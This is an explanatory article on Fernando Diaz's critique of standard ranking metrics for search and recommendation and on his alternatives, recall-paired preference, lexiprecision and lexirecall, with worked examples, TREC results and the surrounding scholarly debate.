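# Fernando Diaz on evaluation metrics for search and recommendation: his critique and his alternatives

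## How rankings are scored, and what Diaz says the scores hide

Search engines and recommender systems both respond to a request with a ranking, a list of items meant to put the most useful ones first. The request is a typed query in search and a user's profile in recommendation. To find out whether a change to such a system improved its rankings, developers usually give each ranking a numerical score and compare the scores.

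Fernando Diaz, an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at Google, has worked on both search and recommendation systems. In a series of papers with several co-authors, he has argued that the usual scores discard much of the information in rankings and favour some users over others. According to Google Research's page *Fernando Diaz*, he has also been a director of research at Spotify and has co-organised several of the public exercises that supply the field's test data.

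### Scoring a ranking without live users

Offline evaluation uses stored data instead of live searches. Its basic materials have changed little since the 1950s and 1960s, according to Sanderson's (2010) survey, *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*. Researchers need a collection of items, a fixed set of requests, and relevance labels that mark which items are useful for each request. They give the system each request and save the ranking it returns. The saved rankings for all the requests are called a run. A metric scores each ranking, and the researchers average the scores over the requests and compare the result with the average for a rival system's run.

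The labels are the expensive part of scoring. Assessors can't read millions of documents, so the organisers of a shared evaluation usually merge the top results from every submitted run, often the first 100 from each, and have them judge only that pool. In recommendation, the labels tend to come from the users themselves. For example, a film counts as relevant for somebody who gave it four stars or more. Most of the search data in Diaz's experiments comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an evaluation programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since November 1992.

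Three metrics matter most here. The symbol p_i is the position of the i-th relevant item, counting from the top of the ranking, and m is the number of relevant items.

Reciprocal rank (RR) is 1/p_1, so it depends only on the position of the first relevant item. Paul Kantor and Ellen Voorhees devised it for searches with a single right answer, where it makes sense. It halves when the answer drops from first place to second but barely changes when it drops from twentieth to twenty-first.

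Average precision (AP) uses the positions of all m relevant items. Precision is the share of items up to a given point in the ranking that are relevant, so at the i-th relevant item, in position p_i, it equals i/p_i. AP is the mean of these m values.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each relevant item a credit that shrinks further down the ranking, adds up the credits, and divides by the sum for a perfect ranking. In the common version, an item at position p_i gets a credit of 1/log2(p_i + 1), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.29 in tenth. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen designed the metric for graded relevance labels, but it also works with yes-or-no labels.

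Suppose a request has three relevant items. Ranking A puts them at positions 1, 5 and 10, and ranking B puts them at 2, 4 and 6.

| Metric | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| AP | (1/1 + 2/5 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.57 | (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.50 |
| NDCG | (1 + 0.387 + 0.289) / 2.131 = 0.79 | (0.631 + 0.431 + 0.356) / 2.131 = 0.67 |

A scores higher on all three metrics, but it is better only for someone who needs just one item. Someone who needs two finds the second at position 4 in B instead of position 5 in A, and someone who needs all three finds the last at position 6 in B instead of position 10 in A.

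### The searcher inside the metric

The observation that people want different amounts is old. The information scientist William Cooper based a measure on it in *Expected search length* (Cooper, 1968). His measure is the number of irrelevant documents a person would have to get through before finding the desired number of relevant ones. Since this depends on the person, Cooper distinguished between users who want a single relevant document, those who want some particular number, and those who want all of them.

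Researchers generally regarded AP as a measure of the system, and some argued that it could not correspond to any believable searcher, because nobody knows in advance how many relevant documents a collection holds. *A new interpretation of average precision* (Robertson, 2008) described such a searcher, who walks down the list and stops, satisfied, at some relevant item. Nobody can tell beforehand which item that will be, so each relevant item is given a probability of being the stopping point. The expected precision at the stopping point is then a weighted average of the values i/p_i, and it equals AP when all the probabilities are 1/m.

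For ranking A, this means that a third of users stop at position 1 (precision 1), a third at position 5 (0.4) and a third at position 10 (0.3), averaging 0.57. If everybody stops at the first relevant item, the same formula gives RR. Individual users don't need to know m, as long as the population varies in this way. Robertson suggested this could happen if subjects that many people write about also take more reading to understand.

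Robertson called the model "very simple" and thought people were more likely to stop after few relevant documents than after many. But the model does mean that anyone who picks a metric also implicitly picks a mix of searchers, and that mix can determine which ranking scores higher. For example, if the groups who want two and three items are equal in size, A has higher expected precision than B when more than roughly 23% of users want only one item. Below that share, B scores higher.

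In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) rewrote 180 TREC topics as short stories about why someone would want the information, then asked crowd workers how many useful documents they expected to need. The tasks ranged from recalling Thailand's former name to working out which recycling schemes had succeeded and what success meant. People's expectations differed substantially, and they also changed significantly with the complexity of the task. The answers don't supply the right probabilities for Robertson's formula, because they record what people expected to need rather than where they actually stopped, but they make it hard to believe that one fixed set of probabilities suits every request.

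### Two complaints

In *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Diaz and Andres Ferraro, then at the Quebec research institute Mila, make two complaints about the standard metrics. The first, which they call low label efficiency, is that the metrics waste labels. Assessors label items all the way down the ranking, but the labels on the lower items barely change the score. The second is low robustness to user behaviour. Two systems can get nearly the same score while treating some groups of users quite differently, because people who want many items have little effect on the score.

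RR has both problems because it uses only one label per ranking and represents only one kind of user. Diaz and Ferraro argue that AP and NDCG have a milder form of the same problems, even though they use all the labels. They take the difference between two rankings' scores and split it by recall level, the number i of relevant items a user wants. This works for many metrics because they are sums with one term for each relevant item. For AP, the term at level i is i × (1/p_i for the first ranking − 1/p_i for the second), and the sum is divided by m. The results for A and B are as follows.

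| Recall level | Position in A | Position in B | AP term | NDCG term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.369 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.044 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | −0.2 | −0.067 |
| Sum | | | +0.2 | +0.258 |
| Difference in score | | | +0.2 / 3 = +0.07 | +0.258 / 2.131 = +0.12 |

A's lead of one position on the first relevant item outweighs B's lead of one position on the second and four on the third. If A's last relevant item were moved down the list, A would still have the higher AP score until that item reached position 30, where the two rankings tie. Under NDCG, A would stay ahead even with the item at position one billion, because its first two relevant items already give it almost all the score it needs to beat B.

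The second complaint needs qualifying for AP. On Robertson's reading, AP already gives the three groups of users equal weight, so its tilt towards the top must come from measuring each group's experience by precision, rather than from the assumed mix of users. Precision changes a lot near the top of a list and much less further down. If the score is instead the average position at which users finish, where lower is better, the winner changes from A to B, with B scoring 4 and A scoring 5.3.

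That measure is also old, and it has the opposite fault. Gaps between positions are usually largest for the last few items, so those items dominate. Evaluators commonly place a relevant item that a system failed to retrieve at the bottom of the collection, and one such item can outweigh all the others. Diaz and Ferraro want something between the two measures. Their method, recall-paired preference, keeps only the sign of the difference at each level.

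One can reply that the tilt is deliberate. Most people who use a web search engine want a few good results and look at the first page, so a metric that ignored this would reflect their experience less accurately. Sanderson's survey says the choice of metric depends on who is searching. A precision score for the top of the list suits web users, while a patent searcher, who has to find every relevant document, needs a metric that covers more of the ranking. Diaz and Ferraro are thinking of the second kind of searcher when they mention systematic reviews and electronic discovery, the search through documents for legal evidence. The complaint about users is therefore strongest where a system serves people with varied needs, or people whose needs nobody has studied. RR may describe users well when they demonstrably want one answer.

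That reply does less to answer the complaint about labels. Even an evaluator who cares only about the top of the list has a limited number of requests to test on, and the lower items provide extra evidence about which system is better. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work in which metrics that include items deep in a ranking showed more statistically significant differences between systems than shallow metrics did, and predicted the shallow metrics' results as well as the shallow metrics themselves did.

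### How much the discounts remove in practice

An example with three items and two invented rankings proves little about real data, so Diaz and Ferraro repeated the split on all 38 runs submitted to the document-ranking task of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. The runs covered 43 requests, with an average of about 153 relevant items per request. At roughly 93% of the recall levels they sampled, one of the two rankings being compared reached the i-th relevant item before the other. But most of those differences contributed almost nothing to the score.

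They did this for NDCG and for rank-biased precision, a metric that multiplies an item's credit by a constant for every step down the list. They set the constant at 0.5, so an item in eleventh place earns about a thousandth of the credit of an item in first place. This made near-zero contributions almost guaranteed for that metric. The NDCG result is more informative because NDCG reduces credit much more gradually.

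The 93% also needs some care because it counts any difference in position, however small. With 153 relevant items to find, most recall levels lie deep in the ranking, where no user would notice whether the hundredth relevant item appeared at position 412 or 415. The analysis shows that the standard scores leave a large amount of recorded difference almost unused. Finding out whether that difference is signal or noise requires testing whether using it distinguishes between systems more reliably.

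Diaz has since extended his complaint about label efficiency beyond search to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. Developers usually grade agents by whether they finish the task. In the benchmarks Diaz studied in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026), that pass-or-fail grade left two agents tied on about 75% of individual tasks. Comparing how quickly each agent made progress cut the ties to about 35%. Diaz notes that this gain depends on the intermediate steps reflecting real progress towards the goal. Similarly, relevance labels far down a ranking help only if somebody would have wanted those items.

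In December 2023 Diaz gave a keynote in Tokyo at NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation exercise modelled on TREC. In the abstract, *The Principles of Depth, Breadth, and Precarity in Developing Metrics for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023), he divides work on improving evaluation into two kinds. Depth means understanding better what makes a system effective on a class of problems that researchers already study. Breadth means asking what effectiveness would be for ways of seeking information that are new or that the field has neglected. He connects his recent work on fairness and preference-based evaluation to a longer tradition of such research, and he promises to close on "the value of seeing evaluation research as brittle and precarious". The word "value" suggests that he is advising people who design metrics, not dismissing their work.

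## Recall-paired preference: comparing two rankings without a metric

Recall-paired preference (RPP) compares two rankings for the same request directly, without scoring each one separately. For each number of relevant items a user might want, Diaz and Ferraro check which ranking delivers that many sooner. Their only assumption about an individual user is that less effort is better, so someone who wants i relevant items will prefer the ranking in which the i-th one comes earlier.

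Researchers had compared rankings directly before RPP. Some showed people two lists of results and asked which was better. Others ran interleaving experiments, in which a search engine merges two rankings into one list and records which ranking's items get more clicks. Both methods need live people, whereas RPP uses stored labels and simulated users.

### How RPP picks a winner

The calculation for one request has three steps.

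1. Find the relevant items in both rankings. The i-th one is at position p_i in the first ranking and p'_i in the second.
2. At each recall level i, record +1 if the first ranking gets there sooner, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they tie.
3. Multiply each result by p(i), the share of users who want exactly i items, and add up the products.

As a formula, with sgn standing for the sign of a number (+1, 0 or −1):

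RPP = Σ p(i) × sgn(p'_i − p_i), summed from i = 1 to m

The share of users, p(i), is easy to confuse with the position, p_i. The result lies between −1 and +1, and a positive value means the first ranking is better.

By default, every recall level gets the same weight, 1/m. Suppose ranking A has relevant items at positions 1, 5 and 10, and ranking B has them at 2, 4 and 6. A reaches the first recall level sooner, and B reaches the other two sooner. RPP is therefore (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, which favors B, although A scores higher on RR, AP and NDCG.

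A loss at one recall level counts the same whether the losing ranking reaches that level at position 50 or never does, so one missing item can't dominate the result as it can in an average of positions. If neither ranking reaches a level, they tie there.

### The weights still describe users

Diaz and Ferraro also tried two sets of weights that give more weight to users who want few items. One makes p(i) proportional to 1/log2(i + 1), the discount in NDCG, and the other makes it proportional to 1/i. Both discounts depend on how many items a user wants, not on where the items are in the ranking. The choice of weights changes whether A or B wins.

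| Weights | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | RPP of A against B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | B |
| 1/log2(i + 1) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.06 | B |
| 1/i | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | +0.09 | A |

So a comparison without a metric still depends on an assumption about who is searching. RPP's advantage is that this assumption is in one place, where an evaluator can see and change it.

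Moffat and Mackenzie (2023), in *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?*, counted how often every reasonable metric must order two rankings the same way. This happens when one ranking is never behind at any recall level, so no choice of RPP weights could reverse the result either. They compared all 110 runs from TREC's 2004 Robust track, a search task with 249 requests. In the top 10 results, one ranking was at least as good for every user in 75% of comparisons, and the two were identical in 8%. In the remaining 17%, the winner depended on the user, so the weights could matter. In the top 100, that share rose to 49%, though this figure is less certain because many documents so far down had no label and counted as irrelevant.

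Moffat and Mackenzie's method returns "don't know" in those cases, including the comparison of A with B. RPP always returns a win, a loss or a tie, so its result could depend on the weights in a large share of deep comparisons.

RPP can also use graded relevance labels. Diaz and Ferraro add simulated users who accept only items above a certain grade, and weight each group of users by the number of items that would satisfy it. Suppose one of the three relevant items is highly relevant and A ranks it first. A then wins an extra comparison, for users who want only highly relevant items. With this weighting, all four comparisons count equally, so A and B now tie at two each.

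The subtopic version handles requests with several meanings or aspects, such as a search for "jaguar", which might be about the animal or the car. It compares the rankings separately for users interested in each subtopic, and also for a group of users who would be satisfied by any relevant item.

### Putting more than two systems in order

Metric scores are numbers, so they always produce an order. Pairwise wins don't have to. Consider three rankings, each with three relevant items.

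| Recall level | Position in C | Position in D | Position in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

C beats D at levels 1 and 3, D beats E at levels 1 and 2, and E beats C at levels 2 and 3. Each wins by two levels to one, so there is no best ranking. The same thing can happen in majority voting, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox. The lexicographic comparisons that Diaz developed later can't produce such cycles.

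To order several systems, Diaz and Ferraro first compute what they call a win rate for each ranking by adding up its RPP values against all the others. In this example, all three win rates are zero. They then combine the results from different requests by Markov chain aggregation, which they chose because it had worked well in other fields. Roughly, this method simulates a random walk that tends to move to systems that beat the current one, and it orders the systems by how much time the walk spends at each. It produces an order even when the wins form a cycle, but it doesn't remove the cycle.

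They also note that a ranking's win rate can change depending on which runs are compared. Suppose a fourth ranking, F, has its relevant items at positions 2, 5 and 10. F beats none of the others, but D beats it by more than C does. D's win rate rises to 2/3 and C's to only 1/3, so D now ranks above C even though C still beats D directly.

This makes RPP awkward for tracking one system over time or for judging how good it is on its own. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in a Measure?*, include both among the reasons for measuring search quality, drawing on their experience with large commercial search engines. A developer who reports an AP of 0.31 gives others a number to compare with their own results on the same test collection. With RPP, others would need the developer's rankings to make that comparison.

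### Results on 16 datasets

Diaz and Ferraro tested RPP on 13 sets of search runs from TREC and three recommendation datasets covering films, books and beers. They first used Kendall's tau to check whether RPP puts systems in roughly the same order as existing metrics. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

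RPP's average tau was 0.86 with AP and 0.87 with NDCG, compared with 0.89 between AP and NDCG. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.86 means the methods agree on 93% of pairs. RPP's average tau with RR was only 0.45, but AP and NDCG agreed with RR almost as poorly. On single requests from the Robust data, RPP chose the same winner as AP or NDCG about 90% of the time, and most disagreements were over small differences in score.

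The main result concerns discriminative power, the percentage of system pairs for which a method finds a statistically significant difference. With 110 systems there are 5,995 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 300 significant differences even if all the systems were equally good. Diaz and Ferraro therefore used Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. The table gives each method's discriminative power on six of the datasets.

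| Dataset | System pairs | RPP | AP | NDCG | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | 5,995 | 63 | 53 | 55 | 23 |
| Deep Learning passages 2020 | 1,711 | 46 | 30 | 21 | 22 |
| Deep Learning documents 2020 | 2,016 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 3 |
| Web 2014 | 435 | 49 | 44 | 50 | 19 |
| MovieLens (films) | 210 | 94 | 89 | 89 | 84 |
| Beer Advocate | 210 | 95 | 93 | 94 | 92 |

RPP separated more pairs than any of the three metrics on 15 of the 16 datasets. On the other, Web 2014, NDCG separated five more than RPP. RPP's gain was large on Robust and the 2020 passages but slight on the 2020 documents. In recommendation, its lead over the best metric was 12 pairs on MovieLens, two on the book data and one on Beer Advocate. Those datasets have thousands of users each, so the older metrics already separated most of the systems. Diaz and Ferraro point out that a more sensitive method would be more useful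 to a developer who studies a small group of users and so has much less data.

RPP's sensitivity also depends on the weights. With weights proportional to 1/log2(i + 1), RPP still separated 61% of the Robust pairs. With 1/i it separated 51%, fewer than AP or NDCG, and it fell behind NDCG on half of the 16 datasets. Much of the extra sensitivity therefore seems to come from the users who want many items, so an evaluator who believes that most people want one or two can't count on it.

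Diaz and Ferraro also removed data to see how quickly each method's order of systems changed. When they removed requests, RPP was about as stable as AP and NDCG, or more stable, while RR's order changed fastest. When they removed labels, RPP was about as stable as NDCG, and AP did badly once they had removed more than half of the labels. These tests compare each method's order with the one it gives on the full data, so a method could do well on them and still favour the wrong systems.

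### Does the size of a gap matter?

RPP records only which ranking is ahead at each recall level, so a lead of one position counts as much as a lead of 500. Suppose one ranking has relevant items at positions 1, 3 and 510 and another has them at 2, 4 and 10. RPP favors the first by two levels to one, although a searcher who needs all three items has to go 500 positions further in it. AP and NDCG also favor the first, so for this searcher RPP is no improvement on the metrics it was meant to replace.

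Keeping the size of the gap would require a scale on which to measure it, and researchers disagree about whether metric scores provide one. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Norbert Fuhr argued that metric scores typically don't form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. On the usual view, averages make sense only on such a scale. RR falls by 0.5 both when the only relevant item moves from first place to second and when it disappears from second place altogether.

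Their remedy is to list every possible ranking of a given length, sort the rankings by score, and replace each score with its place in that order. For RR on lists of three results, the possible scores 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On several TREC collections, the change affected which differences between systems were significant, so they asked which published findings would still hold with the new scores.

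Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that uneven gaps are fine if they match how useful people find the results. Suppose market research showed that users would pay one cent for a ranking with a relevant item in first place, half a cent for second and a third of a cent for third. These payments equal the RR scores, and a company could sensibly average them to predict its income per search. Even spacing would make a drop from 99th place to 100th as bad as a drop from first to second, which Moffat thinks few users would accept.

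Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answered that an interval scale is equally spaced by definition. A claim about averages should remain true after a permitted change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a good reason for the original numbers doesn't guarantee this. They applied the same rule to another of Moffat's examples, a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, and concluded that nobody may average those salaries.

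That conclusion is hard to accept, since the average salary is just the total wage bill divided by the number of professors. Moffat (2023) makes this point in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* and adds that scores have a natural zero, the score of a ranking with nothing relevant in it. By then the dispute had reached peer review, and the organisers of a 2023 conference had asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging RR. The salary example works because everyone agrees what a dollar is, but saying that a user gets exactly twice as much from an RR of 1 as from an RR of 0.5 is a claim about people, and Moffat accepts that anyone who uses the metric has to argue for it.

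RPP avoids part of this problem because, at a single recall level, it uses only the order of two positions, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide how much worse 100th place is than 99th. But it then adds up wins and losses across levels, so a win for one group of users cancels a loss for another group of the same size, however much each group gains or loses. Counting wins this way ignores some of the evidence an evaluator may have about what users value, but it is reasonable when there is no good evidence, because it avoids making up those values.

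### Are the extra differences real?

Thomas and colleagues write that a metric must show differences "whenever—and only when—they truly exist". Discriminative power tests only the first half of this. A method that preferred whichever system returned longer documents might separate almost every pair of systems without measuring their usefulness.

Diaz and Ferraro concede that discriminative power is "not alone sufficient to demonstrate effectiveness", but argue that, together with the high correlations, it suggests that RPP measures what AP and NDCG already measure, only more sensitively. The correlations make it unlikely that RPP measures something irrelevant. But the older metrics showed no clear difference within the extra pairs that RPP separates, so agreement on the other pairs can't show that RPP is right about these.

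This argument is also in some tension with the complaint that AP and NDCG neglect certain users. Thomas and colleagues consider a moderate correlation with an established metric ideal, because a new metric that correlates very highly with an old one "isn't measuring anything new". RPP agrees with AP and NDCG nearly as well as they agree with each other. It may capture something about neglected users on individual requests, but it seldom changes which of two systems scores better overall.

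An evaluation that is sensitive to the wrong thing can be misleading. Thomas and colleagues cite Netflix, where a recommender trained to predict clicks predicted them well but didn't keep more subscribers.

Deviyani and Diaz (2025) tested metrics more directly in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. They damaged systems' outputs and counted how often a metric scored the original above the damaged version. For ranking, they took lists of 100 films from 21 recommenders on MovieLens and swapped several items in each list at random. Every metric's accuracy differed significantly between recommenders, and the order of the metrics by accuracy changed as well. Damage was easiest to detect in lists from the most effective recommender and hardest in lists from one that ranked films at random. A metric's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will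 work on a particular kind of system.

The test has weaknesses, some of which Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge. They can't guarantee that a change makes an output worse, and a random swap can easily improve a bad list. The changes may also be too obvious, or unlike the errors real systems make.

They tested RR, AP, NDCG and several versions of precision and recall, but not RPP. Swapping a single relevant item with an irrelevant one further down would be an easy test for RPP, because the swap can only move recall levels further down the ranking. RPP would always detect this change, and so would AP over the full list. The two methods differ when one ranking is better for some users and worse for others, which such a swap never causes.

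Independent tests of RPP are hard to find. Moffat and Mackenzie call it the "most pertinent prior work" to their own method, but they didn't run it. A useful test would show people pairs of rankings on which RPP and NDCG disagree and ask which ranking they prefer. Diaz and Ferraro suggest using such choices, or clicks from interleaving experiments, to learn the weights p(i) instead of assuming them.

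## Lexiprecision and lexirecall: judging a ranking by its best-served or worst-served user

RPP averages over users who want different numbers of relevant items. In *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, Diaz (2023) later introduced lexiprecision, which instead compares rankings first by how well each serves its best-served user. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2025) introduced lexirecall, which starts with the worst-served user.

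Both methods allow for people who make the same request but want different things. Somebody who types "salsa" may want a recipe or a dance. Someone whose viewing history on a film service contains only *Jaws* and *Piranha* may like horror at sea or horror from the 1970s. A relevance label therefore means only that an item might satisfy someone who makes the request, because any particular person may have already read the document or not be in the mood for the song.

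Each possible user wants a different subset of the m relevant items. Excluding the user who wants none of them, there are 2^m − 1 possible users, which is 7 for three relevant items and more than a million for 20.

### Lexiprecision: breaking the ties in reciprocal rank

Suppose every user stops at the first item they want. With three relevant items, four of the seven possible users want the top one and stop at p_1. Two stop at p_2 and one at p_3. RR is 1/p_1, so it measures how well a ranking does for its best-served users.

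Lexiprecision compares p_1 in the two rankings. If the values are equal, it compares p_2, then p_3, and so on, and the ranking with the lower value at the first difference wins. It therefore agrees with RR except when RR gives a tie, which it tries to break. For example, ranking A has its relevant items at positions 1, 5 and 10, and ranking G has them at 1, 7 and 10. They tie on RR, but A wins under lexiprecision because its second relevant item comes earlier.

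Ties under RR are common now that good systems so often put a relevant item first. On the 2021 documents task of TREC's Deep Learning track, RR tied on 81% of the pairs of rankings that Diaz compared, while lexiprecision tied on 0.2%.

The gains in discriminative power were less even. Diaz tested a sign version, which records only which ranking won, and a size version, which also records the size of the win, measured as the difference in 1/p_i at the deciding level. On the 2021 documents, under Tukey's test, RR separated 4.5% of system pairs, the sign version 11.2% and the size version 6.4%. On Web 2014, RR separated 18.9%, the sign version only 11.7% and the size version 20.0%. Over all 18 datasets, the sign version beat RR on 12 and lost on six, while the size version won on 15 and lost on two. Diaz's statement that both versions outperform RR is therefore true of most datasets but not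 all. The sign version probably loses on some datasets because it counts a narrow win at the third recall level as much as a clear win at the first, which adds noise.

### The dispute over recall

Lexirecall makes the same comparison starting from the other end. It came out of an old argument about recall, the share of all relevant items that a system returns. Recall suits systems that return an unordered set, but researchers also use it for rankings, for example by counting the relevant items in the top 1,000. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra found recall in about 31% of the full papers at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems between 2007 and 2024.

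Zobel, Moffat and Park (2009), in *Against recall*, called this use of recall "indefensible". They thought that people who talked about recall often meant something else, such as how far a user is willing to read, how many meanings of a query the results cover, or totality, which means finding every relevant item. They agreed that lawyers looking for precedents and doctors looking for research might want totality. But someone who needs every relevant item is no more reassured by a system that finds 90% of them than by one that finds 80%, because some are still missing either way.

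Daniel Tunkelang quoted this passage and replied to it in *In Defense of Recall* (The Noisy Channel, 2009). He thought that people hope for total recall but really need to settle the question behind the search. When his wife had gestational diabetes, they searched for a comparison of the risks of a natural birth and a Caesarean. They didn't find one, and they couldn't tell whether one existed or when to stop looking. Still, Tunkelang agreed that recall was a better measure for sets than for rankings.

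Stephen Robertson, who had given AP its interpretation as an average over users, also defended recall. In a 2011 talk, which Tunkelang summarised in *CIKM 2011 Industry Event Stephen Robertson on Why Recall Matters* (The Noisy Channel, 2011), he argued that web search was the exception in its much heavier emphasis on precision than on recall. He cited searches inside companies, along with the familiar cases of legal, patent and medical searches, as examples where recall matters.

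Moffat extends the old complaint about AP, that searchers can't know the total number of relevant items, to every metric that uses this number.

Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra define recall as totality, but they don't measure it as a percentage. They ask how far down the ranking a person has to go to find every relevant item. AP and NDCG are barely sensitive to this depth. If a system ranks all ten relevant items at the top of a collection of 100,000, moving the tenth to the bottom lowers AP by only 0.10 and NDCG by 0.05.

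### The last relevant item and the worst-off user

Total search efficiency (TSE) depends only on p_m, the position of the last relevant item. It equals e(p_m), where e(p) is the credit that an existing metric gives to an item at position p. With AP's credit of 1/p, TSE is 1/p_m, which is RR computed from the last relevant item instead of the first. TSE is 1/10 = 0.10 for ranking A and 1/6 = 0.17 for ranking B, which has relevant items at positions 2, 4 and 6.

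TSE also has a second meaning. The table gives the AP score for each of the seven possible users, counting only the items on that user's list as relevant. "First" means the highest-ranked relevant item in each ranking, so a row may refer to different users in rankings A and B.

| Items the user wants | AP in A | AP in B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.17 |
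| First and second | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| First and third | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Second and third | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The lowest score in each column equals TSE. Diaz and colleagues prove that this always happens for AP, NDCG and a wider family of similar metrics. With these metrics, removing the highest-ranked item from a user's list never raises that user's score. In A, for example, going from all three items to the last two and then to the last one lowers AP from 0.57 to 0.20 to 0.10. Once a single item remains, the score is the credit for its position. The last relevant item has the lowest credit, so no user can score less than e(p_m).

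The worst-off user in this proof is someone who wants only the relevant item ranked last, rather than someone who wants every relevant item. In A, both have to read to position 10, but AP gives the user who wants everything 0.57 for the items found on the way. This helps with Moffat's objection, because someone who wants one particular item can stop on finding it without knowing how many other relevant items exist.

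The result also covers providers, the people or organisations whose items a system ranks. Diaz and colleagues measure a provider's benefit as the total credit for the positions of its relevant items. The worst-off provider has only one relevant item, ranked below all the other relevant items, and so also gets e(p_m). In a ranking of job applicants, TSE measures the benefit both to the lowest-ranked suitable applicant and to an employer who would want only that applicant. TSE ignores providers with no relevant items, who might also benefit from being seen.

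### Breaking ties from the bottom

Rankings A and G both have their last relevant item at position 10, so they tie on TSE. Lexirecall breaks the tie with leximin, a procedure that Diaz and colleagues trace to the economist Amartya Sen. Leximin compares the worst-off members of two populations, then the second worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. The worst-off user has an AP of 0.10 in both rankings. The second worst-off has 0.20 in A and 0.14 in G, so lexirecall places A above G.

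With 20 relevant items, this would mean scoring and sorting a million users for each ranking. Diaz and colleagues prove that the same ranking wins if we compare the positions of the relevant items, from the last one upwards, and choose the ranking with the higher item at the first difference. A and G both have their last relevant item at position 10, but A wins because its second relevant item is at 5 and G's is at 7. The same comparison gives the leximin result for providers. As with lexiprecision, two rankings tie only if their relevant items are in exactly the same positions.

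Lexirecall compares two rankings from their lowest-ranked relevant items upward and stops at the first difference, so the items above that point don't count, however much their positions differ. A ranking with relevant items at positions 8, 9 and 10 beats one with them at 1, 2 and 11, even though most of the possible users would be far better off with the second.

Unlike RPP, lexirecall can in theory give each ranking its own score. The score is a weighted average of the relevant items' positions. Each weight is roughly n times the one before it, where n is the number of items in the collection, so no combination of gains higher up can outweigh a one-place change in the position of the lowest-ranked relevant item. Such a score is hard to calculate in practice. With ten relevant items in a collection of a million, the largest weight would be about 10^54 times the smallest, while ordinary computer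 arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Comparing positions directly avoids the problem.

### Items that a system never returned

Real systems seldom rank a whole collection. They return perhaps 100 or 1,000 results, which may not include every relevant item. Diaz and colleagues follow the common practice of ranking the missing items at the bottom of the collection. If a system finds three of six relevant items in a collection of n items, at positions 2, 3 and 8, the other three go to positions n − 2, n − 1 and n.

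Placing relevant items that a system didn't return straight after the end of its list would reward systems for returning very little. A system that returned nothing would have its m relevant items at positions 1 to m, which is a perfect ranking.

TSE is of little practical use because the pessimistic rule sets p_m = n for every system that misses at least one relevant item, so any two such systems tie. On the 2022 Deep Learning documents task, requests had an average of 1,246 relevant documents and runs returned about 99 documents per request, so no system could have found every relevant document for a typical request.

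On short lists, the rule also makes lexirecall work as ordinary recall with a tie-break. When two lists have the same length, lexirecall first compares how many relevant items each system found, because the system that missed more has a relevant item at the bottom where the other has one on its list. It compares positions only if the counts are equal. A list of 100 with four relevant items, at positions 90, 95, 98 and 100, therefore beats a list of 100 with three, at positions 1, 2 and 3.

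This partly brings back what Zobel and colleagues objected to. They said a person who needs every relevant item would consider a system that finds 90% of them as bad as one that finds 80%, and TSE also rates the two as equally bad. Lexirecall ranks the 90% system higher, which makes sense only if the extra items might satisfy somebody else. Lexirecall therefore depends on the whole population of possible users, unlike the original idea of totality.

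Diaz and colleagues also reject a common adjustment for lists shorter than m, the total number of relevant items. The adjustment divides the number of relevant items found by the length of the list instead of by m. If a list of 100 contains 50 of 200 relevant items, this gives 50/100 instead of 50/200. The result is the list's precision, which doesn't account for the 150 relevant items missing from the list.

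### Results at different depths

The tests used 21 sets of search runs from TREC and 15 recommendation datasets. Twelve of the recommendation datasets came from four Amazon product categories, each with lists of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 results. Diaz and colleagues compared lexirecall mainly with two older measures of recall. One is the share of relevant items that appear in the top 1,000. The other, R-precision, is the share of the first m places that relevant items fill. A and B tie on both measures, because each ranking has all three relevant items in the top 1,000 and one in the first three places, but B wins under lexirecall.

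Lexirecall produced far fewer ties than these measures on the real data, and about as many as AP and NDCG. On lists of more than 1,000 results, it detected a clearly larger number of significant differences than the older recall measures under Tukey's test, but this advantage disappeared as the lists got shorter. Under ordinary paired tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, the advantage was slight even on long lists. The abstract's claim of "substantially higher sensitivity" is fair for long lists under Tukey's test, but too broad for shorter lists or paired tests.

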